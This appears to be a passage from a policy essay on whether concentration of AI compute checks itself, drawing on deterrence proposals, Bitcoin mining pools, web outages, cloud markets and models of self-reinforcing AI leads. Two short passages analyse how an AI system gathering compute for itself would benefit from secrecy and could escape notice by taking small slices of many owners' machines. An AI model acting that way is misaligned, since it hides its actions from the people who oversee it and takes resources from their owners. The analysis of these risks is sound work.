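Delaney estimates a chance of about 25% that MAIM slows AI development by six months or more, which he gets by multiplying three probabilities. He puts a 70% chance on China expecting a unilateral American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China does expect this, he gives a 60% chance that it would attack in ways that delayed US work by at least six months. If it did, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down.

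Even then, the United States might keep its lead. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so a six-month delay that affected only American work would nearly close the gap. But Delaney expects China would probably accept limits on its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. If both countries slowed equally, the gap in capability would remain, and so would the far larger gap in compute.

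Some of the critics would protect AI projects instead of leaving them open to attack. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, and proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI while they disperse and harden their own. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also recommends making the AI industry more resilient, without trying to win the race or slow it. These proposals might reduce the risk of war, but they would weaken sabotage as a check on whoever is ahead.

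MIRI would move the trigger much earlier, to the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Rivals could see these more easily than progress in software, and the threat would apply to the build-up of compute itself. But the aim would be to prevent advanced AI altogether, so states that want its benefits would have to give them up.

### What suppliers can refuse

Chipmakers can hold a leader back without attacking anyone, and they have a commercial reason to, because a customer that bought most of their output could dictate prices. If a leader would keep gaining share until its sites cost 25% more, a supplier would have to charge it about 42% more for hardware than it charges everyone else to stop those gains, because hardware is only about 60% of the cost of a site.

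If a chipmaker sold fewer chips to the leading AI company and more to smaller buyers, compute would be less concentrated, though the chipmaker would then have great power over who could grow. The leader could respond by designing its own chips, as Google does, but it would still need a factory to make them. Governments can put pressure on chip factories, and Hendrycks and Khoja think powerful states could block the supply of the best AI hardware for months or years. Control over who could grow would then pass from companies to states.

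Electricity companies and local planners usually decide what gets built where without considering how much a company already owns elsewhere. If a grid operator refuses all new connections, existing owners keep their sites and newcomers can't enter. Around Dublin, new data centre connections almost stopped after Ireland's energy regulator tightened its rules in 2021, but companies already connected could keep operating.

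The effect on concentration depends on how the grid operator rations power. Suppose one company owns half of a region's 1,000 megawatts of data centres, and the grid can supply another 500 megawatts. If each company gets new power in proportion to what it already uses, the largest company's share stays at 50%. If all the new power goes to smaller companies, its share drops to 33%. Planners rarely have a reason to favour the smaller companies, since people who object to data centres tend to worry about electricity bills, water and noise. The largest companies can also build their own power stations or move to another region.

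### Break-ups and nationalisation

Competition law can reduce concentration directly. If a court split Google's 25% of the world's AI compute equally between two companies, the Herfindahl index would fall by about 310 points, from 1,240–1,380 to 930–1,070.

Courts work slowly, though. The US government sued Standard Oil in 1906, and the Supreme Court upheld its break-up in 1911. If the world's compute triples each year, it grows 243-fold in five years, so the chips that existed when such a case began would provide only about 0.4% of the world's compute when it ended. The court would have to divide the business that buys new chips, because dividing up the old ones would achieve almost nothing.

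Other rules can help the companies they are supposed to restrain. Compliance costs of $50 million a year are 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in sales and 10% for one with $500 million. Unless a regulator exempts small companies or sets stricter rules for large ones, regulation may make the market more concentrated.

Nationalisation would stop a company's growth by transferring its compute to a larger owner. If the US government took over the AI compute of the five largest owners, it would control 71% of the world's total and the Herfindahl index would exceed 5,000. The American share of the world's compute would stay the same, but one government would make the decisions that five companies make now. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a state-run project to monopolise superintelligence would provoke other states, so a government that nationalised compute could face more resistance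 abroad.

Fear of nationalisation could limit a company before any takeover. Suppose investors want an average return of 10% a year and see a 5% annual chance of losing everything to the state. They then need a return of almost 16% in years without a takeover. An investment that earns 20% in those years stops being worthwhile when the annual risk passes about 8%. The fear limits concentration only if the risk rises with the company's share and the state pays much less than the company is worth, because the prospect of a fair price would not discourage growth.

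Governments can also gain influence over a company without buying it, by attaching conditions to permits, contracts or help with security. The company keeps the same share of compute, but the state has more say in how the company uses its chips.

### What governments did in 2026

In the autumn of 2026, an official at the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection and competition law, confirmed an industry-wide investigation that includes OpenAI and Anthropic (Reuters, *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI*, 2026). Axios described it as an inquiry into AI safety. Both developers rent most of their compute, so even a heavy penalty would barely change who owns the world's chips.

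On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a voluntary accord with President Trump. They committed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). None of those measures limits how much compute a company may own, though the accord may give the government a little more influence over the companies that signed it.

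The United States and China had agreed a few days earlier to open a channel for AI incidents and to hold regular talks, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The channel could help prevent the mistaken attacks that MAIM's critics fear, but it doesn't restrict what either country builds.

None of these steps has visibly reduced a leader's share. The five largest owners' share of the world's compute was probably flat or slightly lower by the autumn, but growing chip sales to smaller cloud companies, which began long before September, explain that better than these steps do. Electricity shortages delay the largest owners and their competitors alike. US export controls may have affected shares more than any of these measures, and they favour the United States, which is already ahead.

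### Why resistance may come too late

Rivals need time to notice a growing lead and then to agree on a response. Suppose each step takes six months. By the time they act, a lead that doubles every two years will be 1.4 times as large, while one that doubles every two months will be 64 times as large. A coalition that could have stopped the leader at the start of the year might be unable to by the end.

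A leader can lengthen the delay by hiding its progress. Companies can't easily conceal a large data centre, but they can keep a new model for internal use. Arnold expects states to spread false information about how advanced they are, since a state that seems to be behind is less likely to be sabotaged. An AI system that was gathering compute for itself would have even more reason for secrecy, because being discovered could unite companies and governments against it, even if they agree on little else.

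Some rivals may see no need to resist. Delaney points out that China might not attack American projects if it expected to catch up quickly by copying them. The rapid spread of AI capability could therefore weaken balancing against the leader. A follower that had relied on copying might discover too late that it lacked the chips to run the leader's best models, or that the leader had stopped releasing them.

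Companies and governments may gain more from helping the leader than from resisting it. SpaceX, for example, rented capacity at its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic, apparently because it valued having a tenant more than weakening a rival. Countries that depend on American chips, cloud services or military protection have similar reasons to stay on good terms with the United States. Each company or country that sides with the leader strengthens it and leaves fewer resources for a coalition against it.

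## What happened in older digital infrastructure

Companies that side with a leader strengthen it, but they can also leave. In June 2014 the largest group of Bitcoin miners reached half of the network's computing power, and many of its members quickly moved their machines elsewhere. Website owners and cloud customers have had similar reasons to leave large suppliers, but most seem to have stayed.

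### Bitcoin miners and the GHash.io pool

Bitcoin is a digital currency that relies on miners, the owners of specialised computers, to keep its accounts instead of a bank or company. Miners compete to solve a puzzle, and about every ten minutes one of them succeeds, adds a block of transactions to a public record and collects newly issued bitcoins. A miner's chance of winning equals its share of the network's computing power, as in a contest success function with a decisiveness of 1.

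A small Bitcoin miner's income is very irregular. A miner with a ten-thousandth of the network's computing power wins a block every 69 days on average and has a 65% chance of earning nothing in a given month. Most miners therefore join pools, which combine their members' computing power and share the rewards. The monthly income of a pool with 1% of the network's power typically varies by about 15% around its average, and that of a pool with 30% by about 3%. Larger pools attract members because their income is steadier, but a pool that is already large gains little more steadiness by growing.

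*Bitcoin* (2014), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's Liberty Street Economics blog, explains that a mining pool with more than half of the network's computing power can reverse its own payments or refuse to process other people's transactions. Either could destroy confidence in the currency.

The Bitcoin mining pool GHash.io alarmed miners twice in 2014. In January it held more than 42% of the network's computing power, and CoinDesk's *Bitcoin Miners Ditch Ghash.io Pool Over Fears of 51% Attack* reports that this fell to 38% within a day as miners left. GHash.io promised to stay below 40% but broke that promise in June, according to SiliconANGLE's *Did GHash.io deliver another empty promise?* (2014). *On Mining* (Buterin, 2014), a post on the Ethereum blog, reports that the pool held over 45% for many hours and at one point reached 51%, before miners withdrew their computing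 power.

BitFury, which had large mining sites in Finland and Iceland, was one of the miners that left GHash.io. CoinDesk's *BitFury Pulls 1PH/s of Mining Power from Ghash.io Amid Community Uproar* (2014) reports that the company had already moved some of its machines and planned to move more within 72 hours. In July GHash.io promised again to stay below 40%. *GHash commits to 39.99% hashrate cap at mining summit* (Pick, 2014) adds that Bitcoin's price fell by as much as 11% in 12 hours during the June episode before recovering.

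Leaving a pool was easy and cost almost nothing, because a miner only had to change a setting on its machines and it kept the machines. The machines were of little use for anything but mining, so they would have become nearly worthless if a pool had abused its power and Bitcoin had collapsed as a result. Members could reduce that risk by switching to another pool.

The pool's operator had less at stake than its members. Liberty Street Economics calculates that a holder of 51% of the network in late 2014 would earn $734,400 a day, or about $434,000 after electricity costs, and would risk that income by abusing its position. But this calculation treats the pool as a single owner, and an operator that took 2% of the revenue as a fee would earn only about $15,000 a day.

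Princeton CITP's *Bitcoin Mining Now Dominated by One Pool* (2014) makes a related point, which it calls the coalition argument. GHash.io coordinated other people's machines, so its power depended on keeping its members. According to the post, this argument is incomplete because a pool that cheated could use some of the proceeds to pay its members to stay.

Members also had a reason to stay and let others leave. When a miner with a ten-thousandth of the network's computing power switches pools, its old pool's share drops by only 0.01 percentage points, and nearly all the benefit goes to other people. Leaving probably still limited concentration because it was easy and some members were large. *A Deep Dive into Bitcoin Mining Pools* (2019) later found that in each of the three largest pools, fewer than 18 members received more than half of the payouts it could identify, so a few members could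 shrink such a pool dramatically by leaving.

### Fees as a brake on large pools

The economists Cong, He and Li proposed a mechanism that slows the concentration of mining pools even if no one worries about concentration or acts in the public interest. In their 2021 model, larger pools charge higher fees, attract proportionally fewer new miners and therefore grow more slowly. They found support for these predictions in data on Bitcoin mining.

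In the model in *Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* (2021), a pool's initial size comes from passive miners, who may stay where they are out of inattention, while active miners choose between pools. For example, a pool might attract 5 more units of computing power by cutting its fee from 2% to 1%, with each unit earning 1. Fee income would then fall from 0.60 to 0.35 for a pool with 30 units of passive power, but rise from 0.04 to 0.07 for a pool with 2 units. The large pool therefore keeps its fee at 2%, and the small pool undercuts it.

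A large pool also gains less than a small pool does by bringing new machines into the network. The reward for each block is fixed, so every additional machine takes some income from all the others. If a pool has 40 of the network's 100 identical machines and recruits a new one, it has 41 of 101, and its share of the rewards rises by 0.59 percentage points. A pool that starts with 5 machines gains 0.94 points, because less of the new machine's income comes from the pool's existing members.

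*Proof-of-Work Cryptocurrencies* argues that the model omits another limit on concentration, one seen in 2014. Miners' income and wealth depend on the health of the network, so they have a reason to leave a pool that becomes too large.

Since then, however, mining has become more concentrated. The Hungarian newspaper article *Így bukik meg a Bitcoin legfontosabb ígérete a számok tükrében* (Világgazdaság, 2026) reports that in May 2017 the two largest pools held less than 30% of the network's power and the six largest less than 65%. *DECENT-BRM* (2024) puts the two largest, Foundry USA and AntPool, at 45%. By December 2025 the six largest pools were mining about 90% of blocks. In 2026 Foundry has about 30% of the power, AntPool 18–19%, and the next two pools together 25%. These four pools alone add about 1,550 points to mining's Herfindahl index, more than the total of 1,240 to 1,380 for all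 owners of AI compute.

No pool has close to half of the mining power, as Cong, He and Li's model would predict. But miners who would leave a pool with 51% have little reason to leave one with 30% just because another has 19%. The risk of losing miners seems to have limited the size of the largest pool without stopping a few pools from gathering most of the power, and those pools could still act together.

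Smaller pools can also disappear. *Binance Pool Exit Sharpens Bitcoin Mining Concentration Concerns* (Brooks, 2026) reported that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance would close its pool in November, which was pushing miners towards larger ones. The published shares may understate the concentration, because some small pools are suspected of working for larger ones while putting their own names on the blocks (HackerNoon, *Bitcoin Mining's Centralization Threat*).

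### Websites after the attack on Dyn

In October 2016 attackers overwhelmed Dyn, a company that ran domain-name services for many popular websites. These services translate a site's name into the numerical address of its servers. Without them, visitors cannot reach a site even if its servers are working.

A website can reduce this risk by using two providers. If each provider fails 0.1% of the time, a site that relies on one is unreachable for almost nine hours a year. If the failures are independent and either provider can do the job alone, a site that uses both is unreachable for about 32 seconds.

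The attack prompted *Oh, What a Fragile Web We Weave* (2018), a study of how far websites depended on outside domain-name services, content delivery networks (which store copies of a site's pages close to its visitors) and certificate authorities (which vouch for a site's identity). Most web services had little or no redundancy among these suppliers, and a small number of suppliers could become a critical weakness of the web. Some of the dependence was indirect. A site might hire two companies without realising that both relied on the same third one.

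The study's conclusions don't show how many of Dyn's own customers left or added a second provider. But they suggest that most site owners still relied on a single provider after Dyn's well-known failure.

Relying on one provider can make financial sense for an individual site owner. If a site loses $10,000 for every hour it is offline and its owner expects one eight-hour outage every five years, the expected loss is $16,000 a year. A second provider that costs $2,000 a month in fees and staff time would cost $24,000 a year, so the owner does better to accept the occasional outage. But when thousands of owners make the same choice and use the same provider, that provider becomes a very attractive target for attackers.

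Leaving a provider doesn't necessarily reduce concentration either. If Dyn's customers had moved to a larger competitor, the market would have become more concentrated.

### Shared protection against floods of traffic

The attack on Dyn was a denial-of-service attack, in which hijacked devices send a target more traffic than it can handle. One defence is to have enough spare capacity to absorb and filter the traffic. A company that protects many sites can do this much more cheaply than each site could alone, because attackers rarely hit all of them on the same day.

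The table gives an invented example. Each site has a 1% chance of an attack each day, independently of the others, and absorbing an attack takes 10 units of capacity. The shared defenders have enough capacity that they run short less than once a century.

| Who defends the site | Capacity needed per site | If attacks are ten times as large |
|---|---|---|
| The site alone | 10 | 100 |
| A defender with 1,000 customers | 0.25 | 2.5 |
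| A defender with 10,000 customers | 0.15 | 1.5 |

A site that can afford 20 units of capacity can defend itself against the smaller attacks. Once attacks grow tenfold, it has to buy protection, and larger defenders can charge less for it. It also becomes harder for new defenders to enter the market, because they need enough capacity for at least one full attack before they can protect their first customer.

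Higher defence costs therefore increase concentration here, whereas the self-limiting argument predicts that they would reduce it. Customers can leave a large defender, but they would face attacks alone if they protected themselves, so most would move to another large defender. The strength of this effect depends on how large attacks are and how often they coincide. If attackers hit all 1,000 customers at once, the shared defender would need 10,000 units, as much as if each site had defended itself.

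A small AI developer that rents space in a hyperscaler's guarded data centre makes a similar trade. It pays for a share of the fences and security staff, and the hyperscaler grows a little.

### Privacy law and the largest vendors

Legal duties to protect data can also favour large suppliers. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), enforced since 25 May 2018, restricts how companies handle personal data, including cookies, the small files websites use to recognise a visitor's browser. Fines can reach 4% of a company's global revenue.

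Most websites use outside vendors to sell advertising, host videos or measure their audience. In *Privacy & market concentration* (2022), Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg studied how the GDPR changed these relationships. Throughout 2018, they visited more than 27,000 leading websites through a connection that appeared to come from France, and recorded which vendors' systems each site contacted. Their initial data contained over 375,000 links between sites and vendors, about 14 per site.

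| Change from before the GDPR | One week after enforcement began | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Links to all vendors | −15% | Back to the earlier level |
| Concentration among all vendors | +17% | Back to the earlier level |
| Links to advertising vendors | −24% | −6% |
| Concentration among advertising vendors | +25.3% | +6.3% |

Sites made three quarters of the initial cuts within two days of the deadline, and they were more likely to keep the biggest vendors. Google and Facebook accounted for most of the increase in concentration. A vendor can gain share this way without winning new customers. If one vendor serves 80 sites and eight others serve 10 each, the large vendor has half of the 160 links between sites and vendors. If sites then drop 24 links to the small vendors, the large vendor's share rises to 59%.

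Johnson and colleagues suggest that sites may prefer large vendors because they offer better products or comply better with the law, which reduces the site's legal risk. The increase in concentration didn't depend on whether a site asked visitors for consent, so it seems to have come from the sites' choices rather than their visitors'. It was also pronounced among vendors that handled personal data, as one would expect if legal risk was the reason.

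The later rebound is harder to interpret. European regulators issued few fines in 2018, so sites may have decided that the risk was smaller than they had feared. But vendor use had been growing for years, and the researchers had no clean comparison group of unaffected sites, so they put more weight on the estimates for the first week.

Size did eventually attract regulators' attention. In December 2020 the French regulator fined Google €100 million and Amazon €35 million over cookies, but the law had started to push websites towards large vendors two and a half years earlier.

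The closest parallel for AI would be a law that made customers liable for leaks from the models they use. Cautious customers would probably choose the developer with the best-known security team, even if every developer had to meet the same standard.

### Cloud customers after the outages of 2025

A failure at a large cloud company can stop thousands of businesses at once. Amazon and Microsoft both had major outages in October 2025. If customers had responded as Bitcoin miners did, the two companies' market shares should have dropped soon afterwards.

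The table shows estimates by the market analysts Synergy Research Group. The first row comes from its *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) and the second from TechInsights' *GenAI Helps Drive Quarterly Cloud Revenues to $119 Billion*. The 2026 figures come from Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026), ITPro's *Cloud infrastructure spending just hit an eight-year high* (2026) and TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026).

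| Quarter | Amazon | Microsoft | Google | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Third, 2025 | 29% | 20% | 13% | 63% (before rounding) |
| Fourth, 2025 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| First, 2026 | 28% | 21% | 14% | 63% |
| Second, 2026 | 28% | 20% | 15% | 63% |
| Third, 2026 | 26% | 19% | 16% | 61% |

Amazon's market share fell by one percentage point in the quarter of the outages, and Microsoft's rose by one. Changes that small may be due to rounding. Omdia's *Global Cloud Infrastructure Spending Rose 29% in Q4 2025* (2026) reports that Amazon's cloud revenue growth accelerated to 24% in that quarter. It uses a separate count, which puts Amazon's share at 32%. Some customers may have left or moved part of their work, but too few to show in these figures.

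Moving to another cloud usually means transferring large amounts of data and rewriting software that depends on the old provider's services. If a move costs $5 million and reduces a company's expected losses from outages by $200,000 a year, it takes 25 years to pay for itself. Many customers have also signed long contracts. By Omdia's figures, Amazon had a backlog of $244 billion at the end of 2025, which is cloud revenue that customers have committed to but Amazon has not yet earned. That is nearly seven quarters of cloud revenue.

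Amazon's share has still fallen over the longer term. It was over 32% in 2021, according to Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025), so it took about five years to lose six points, while GHash.io lost four points in a day. Amazon's cloud business could also grow rapidly as its share slowly fell, because the whole market is about fifteen times as large as it was a decade ago.

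Most of Amazon's recent loss of market share came almost a year after the outages. Its cloud revenue grew 39% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, but the market grew 55%. That difference alone would cut a 29% share to 26%. ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) reports that Google gained three percentage points over the same period. SpaceX reached 3% of the market, and Anthropic and the neocloud CoreWeave had 2% each.

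Amazon lost share because others grew faster, mostly by selling AI services. Its size may have contributed, since a large company finds it harder to keep up with a market that grows by half in a year, but these figures don't show that the cost of protecting its cloud held it back.

The three largest companies' combined market share has barely changed, going from 61% in the third quarter of 2023 to 63% two years later and back to 61% in 2026. Synergy's chief analyst, John Dinsdale, expects many of the newcomers to struggle to make a profit and some to merge or sell up, which could reverse the recent decline.

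### Whether users of AI compute could leave in the same way

In these cases, concentration quickly limited itself only in Bitcoin mining, where members could leave easily and would have suffered by staying. Website owners and cloud customers also suffer from outages, but a backup or a move costs them more than they expect to lose. Customers who want protection from attacks or legal risk have a reason to stay because they benefit from a supplier's size. One clear example is weak evidence for a general rule, but the rule fits the costs and incentives in each case.

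The miners also had good information. The public record shows which pool claims each block, so anyone could watch GHash.io's share rise, and everyone knew it would become dangerous at half. Estimates of who owns AI compute, by contrast, appear months late, and nobody knows what share would be dangerous.

AI compute differs most from mining in who owns the machines. GHash.io's members took their computers with them when they left. Google owns its chips and keeps them when a developer stops renting them. It can then use them itself or, as long as chips are scarce, rent them to someone else.

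A developer that rents its compute is more exposed to suppliers and customers leaving. Its compute providers can refuse to renew its contracts, and its customers can switch to another model, often with little work if they use a standard connection. But a customer who worries that the developer is becoming too powerful has the same problem as the small miner, because leaving alone makes almost no difference and may mean giving up a better model. Customers are more likely to leave over price or quality, so their leaving would limit a developer only if its size made its product worse or more expensive.

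People and companies can leave a state only by moving abroad, and they can't take a data centre with them. The state can also forbid them to export chips.

An AI system that ran on other people's machines would most resemble GHash.io. Each owner could switch off their machines and would have a strong reason to, because they would be paying for the electricity while someone else used their chips. But owners would first have to notice the system. If it took 1% of the compute of each of 10,000 owners, it might go unnoticed for a long time, and it would lose very little whenever one of them found it.

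## How a lead feeds its own growth, and what a defence cost changes

Customers who stay with a large supplier also pay for its expansion. An AI developer can spend their money on compute, learn from the data they produce and spread the cost of training over more customers. It can also use its models to help build better ones. If these feedback loops are strong enough, a lead keeps growing even as the cost of defending it rises.

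### Revenue, data and the cost of training

A company that reinvests its revenue gets larger, but its share of compute grows only if it earns more on each unit of compute than its rivals do. Suppose two developers own compute worth $20 billion and $10 billion and reinvest everything they earn. If both earn 20% a year, the larger one stays twice as large. If the larger one earns 30% because customers pay more for a better model, while the smaller one still earns 20%, the lead grows to about 4.5 to 1 in ten years. If the larger one also had to pay a defence cost of 10% of its holding each year, and the smaller one didn't, the lead would stay at 2 to 1.

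Developers can also fund growth with investors' money. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, put typical revenue growth at AI companies at about threefold a year, but note that outside investment pays for most of these companies' spending. A leader can therefore buy compute before it has earned the money, if investors expect it to do well. A rival with rich backers can do the same, so a lead feeds its own growth less reliably than it would if revenue were the only source of funding.

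Training costs favour large developers more directly, because a developer pays to train a model once, however many people use it. If training costs $5 billion and serving each customer costs $10, a developer with 100 million customers spends $60 per customer, while one with 10 million spends $510. The smaller developer can close some of this gap by copying or by training a cheaper model, but it can't spend as much on training as the leader and charge the same prices.

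The same model can also serve many industries. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) gives the example of a language model that can plan a holiday and check code for errors. It concludes that these economies of scale and scope will probably leave a small number of companies selling the most advanced models. The market would be highly concentrated, but two or three companies could each have enough customers to pay for training, and competition between them could then keep any one of them from gaining a large lead.

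Using a model also produces data that can improve it, and a better model attracts more users. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026) argues that the market tips towards a natural monopoly once this feedback is strong enough relative to how quickly data lose their value. It argues that training on human feedback and synthetic data has pushed the industry past that threshold, and suggests a tax on data or compulsory sharing as remedies.

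An established company's lead in data depends heavily on how quickly data go out of date. If data lose half their value each year, a company that collects 100 units a year ends up with a stock worth 200, and a newcomer that collects just as much has 175 after three years. If data lose only a tenth each year, the established company's stock levels off at 1,000, and the newcomer has 271 after three years. The threshold in the paper comes from theory, and Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of what developers spend on data, so it is hard to tell which case is closer to the truth.

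### AI that speeds up AI research

Recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI, could be the fastest feedback. Cunningham and colleagues ask when it would become self-sustaining, with progress accelerating even if the number of researchers and the amount of compute stopped growing. Automating all the research wouldn't guarantee this, because each new idea might be harder to find than the last.

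They measure each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in an output when an input rises by 1%. The strength of a feedback loop is the product of the elasticities around it. After some rearranging, their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × research gain from better AI × capability gain from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the first factor by comparing how fast algorithms improve with how fast research effort grows. Both have roughly tripled each year, so the factor is about 1. They estimate the third using Epoch AI's capabilities index, where making algorithms 2.7 times as efficient adds about 6.5 points. The loop therefore sustains itself only if each extra point makes research at least 1/6.5, or about 15%, more productive.

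The second factor is the hardest to measure. Engineers at Anthropic estimated that an early version of its Claude Mythos model made them four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained about 16 index points since early 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI helped engineers. A fourfold increase in productivity over 16 points is about 9% per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they think it is getting stronger.

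This conclusion could easily be wrong in either direction. Their fourfold figure is self-reported, and they consider it very likely too high. If the gain was really twofold, each point added only about 4% instead of 9%. But they also cite an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year when all stages of training are counted, while their own calculation uses threefold. With research effort still tripling, the tenfold rate would lower the threshold from 15% to about 7%, and 9% would be enough to exceed it.

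Other evidence from 2026 suggests that AI's contribution to research is growing. In an Anthropic test of research decisions, Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April, while Claude models from 2025 did so 50% of the time. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute running internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. That increase shows how much OpenAI values these models, but it doesn't measure how much faster its research has become.

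The loop could also stall for several reasons. Automated researchers still need compute for experiments, and better algorithms may need larger training runs before they show any benefit. AI may also speed up only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI makes one of them ten times as efficient. Total compute falls by 45%. Even if that process needed no compute at all, the total would fall by only half, and further progress would depend on the process AI couldn't improve. Cunningham and colleagues call this kind of temporary acceleration a growth spurt.

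AI might also become very good at tasks whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and making code run faster, but improve much more slowly elsewhere. A developer could then have a runaway lead in those fields and an ordinary one in the rest of the economy.

Revenue adds a second loop, because a better model earns money that buys more training compute. Cunningham and colleagues derive the condition for the combined loops but have not yet estimated it. The revenue loop's strength can be roughly estimated for a developer whose revenue triples while its models gain 15 points. If the better models cause all of that growth, and compute grows in proportion to revenue, the loop has a strength of about 0.5. At 9% per point, the research loop has a strength of just under 0.6, so the two together slightly exceed the threshold of 1. Both figures are on the high side, but they suggest that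 reinvestment could matter about as much as AI research.

### A lead can become decisive without a sudden jump

A feedback that speeds up the leader may speed up its rivals too. The table shows what happens to a fourfold lead when both sides have the same feedback and neither copies the other. Each side's technology, A, grows by 0.1 × A^E a year, where E is the total elasticity, including the effect of ideas becoming harder to find.

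| Total elasticity (E) | Lead at the start | After 5 years | After 9 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 to 1 | 3.2 to 1 | 2.9 to 1 |
| 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 | 4 to 1 |
| 1.5 | 4 to 1 | 9 to 1 | 121 to 1 |

Below 1, the leader's growth rate falls as its technology improves, so the follower catches up in relative terms even without copying. Above 1, the leader always grows faster than the follower because it is further along the same path. A lead therefore starts to feed its own growth at the same threshold where acceleration becomes self-sustaining. In the last row, the formula makes the leader's technology infinite in year ten, so something outside the formula must slow it down before then.

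The table shows no sudden jumps. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) argues that a project could gain such an advantage without a sudden leap in technology. He considers a "soft takeoff", in which AI transforms the world as the Industrial Revolution did, but 10 to 100 times faster. If technology advances ten times as fast as usual, a three-year lead is worth 30 ordinary years. At 100 times the usual speed, a lead of less than four months is worth as much. Kokotajlo argues that states have dominated others with leads of that size, and that a leading AI project could keep its lead partly by hoarding its innovations.

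His argument fails if leaks speed up tenfold or more along with everything else, because the leader's head start in months would then shrink. He later wrote that a main step in his original argument was seriously flawed and published a revised version.

Tom Davidson gives an economic version in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). Countries that grow at the same exponential rate keep their relative sizes. But after AI can do all human work, growth might keep accelerating, as in the last row of the table, and the leading country's share of world output would then keep rising. Davidson says the leader could eventually produce more than 99% of the world's output without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm, but only if it tried hard to.

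Davidson deliberately leaves out whether other countries would intervene by force. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks that even a small nation could outgrow everyone else if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and nobody attacked it or imposed a very strict trade embargo. Once AI systems did all the research, there would be no human researchers to bribe or recruit, so leaks would slow down. But a small nation would have the most trouble preventing an attack or an embargo.

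### RAND's model of a widening lead

Sytsma's model of decisive economic advantage combines several of these feedbacks. It has two competing blocs, a leader and a follower, so the lead belongs to a state or a group of states. The model assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and does what its owners want.

The model follows three gaps between the blocs: x for the quality of their AI, z for how widely they use it, and h for their hardware. Each is the logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. The gaps change each year by

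dx/dt = φ + λ_x x + β × min(z, h)

dz/dt = ξ + ρx + λ_z z − τ × max(0, z − h)

dh/dt = ψ + μy + λ_h h

where y is the gap in income. If capital moves quickly to wherever it is most productive, y is x + z, or x + h when a shortage of hardware limits the use of AI. A leader whose AI is twice as good and does three times as much work then has six times the income. If capital moves slowly, the income gap takes longer to open.

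| Parameter | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Temporary head starts in technology, use and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λ_x | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λ_z | The same for use | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λ_h | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | How much wider use improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much better technology widens use | 0 to 1 |
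| μ | How much extra income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage limits use | 0.1 to 0.9 |

A negative λ means that a gap tends to close, for instance because the follower imitates the leader. When λ is −0.14, the gap halves in about five years. A positive λ_x means that better AI helps the leader improve its AI faster than the follower can catch up, which always widens the gap in the model.

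The gap can also widen when λ_x is negative. If there is plenty of hardware, this happens when

βρ > λ_x λ_z

For example, suppose the gaps in technology and use start equal, and each would shrink by 20% a year on its own. If each gap also grows every year by 10% of the other, both shrink by about 10% a year. If each grows by 30% of the other, both grow by about 10% a year. λ_x λ_z is 0.04 in both cases, while βρ is 0.01 in the first and 0.09 in the second. Sytsma calls this feedback between use and technology the development flywheel.

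When hardware is scarce and capital moves quickly, the condition for a widening gap becomes

βμ > λ_x (λ_h + μ)

assuming that λ_x + λ_h + μ is negative. The leader spends its extra income on hardware, which lets it use more AI and learn more from that use. Scarcity can then protect the leader, because the follower can't afford to catch up. Sytsma points out that this can happen even if the technology itself spreads fairly freely.

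### What the simulations found and what they assumed

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with parameters drawn at random from these ranges. The head start lasted between three and 24 months and then faded. The blocs converged in about 20% of the runs. The leader reached 100 times the follower's income within 20 years in 39% of runs with a three-month head start and slow capital, and in 62% of runs with a 24-month head start and fast capital.

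A hundredfold gap would be very hard to reverse. If the leader spent a tenth of its income on hardware, it would spend ten times the follower's entire output every year. In the remaining runs, roughly 28% of the total, the gap was widening but had not reached that level. Those runs count as divergence even though the leader's income after 20 years was on average only 1.3 times the follower's, so the two blocs would look almost equal for two decades.

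Self-reinforcing technology was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap, which took about ten years on average. Most of the others involved reinvestment in hardware and took longer. Only two runs reached that gap through the development flywheel alone, because growing use of AI usually ran into a shortage of hardware.

Sytsma also tested policies a follower could adopt once the leader had five times its income. Under "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips, slows the leader's research and makes it harder for the leader to turn income into hardware. "Ecosystem containment" limits the leader's sales in other countries. The table shows how often the strong version of each policy prevented a hundredfold gap.

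| Policy | With self-reinforcing technology | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

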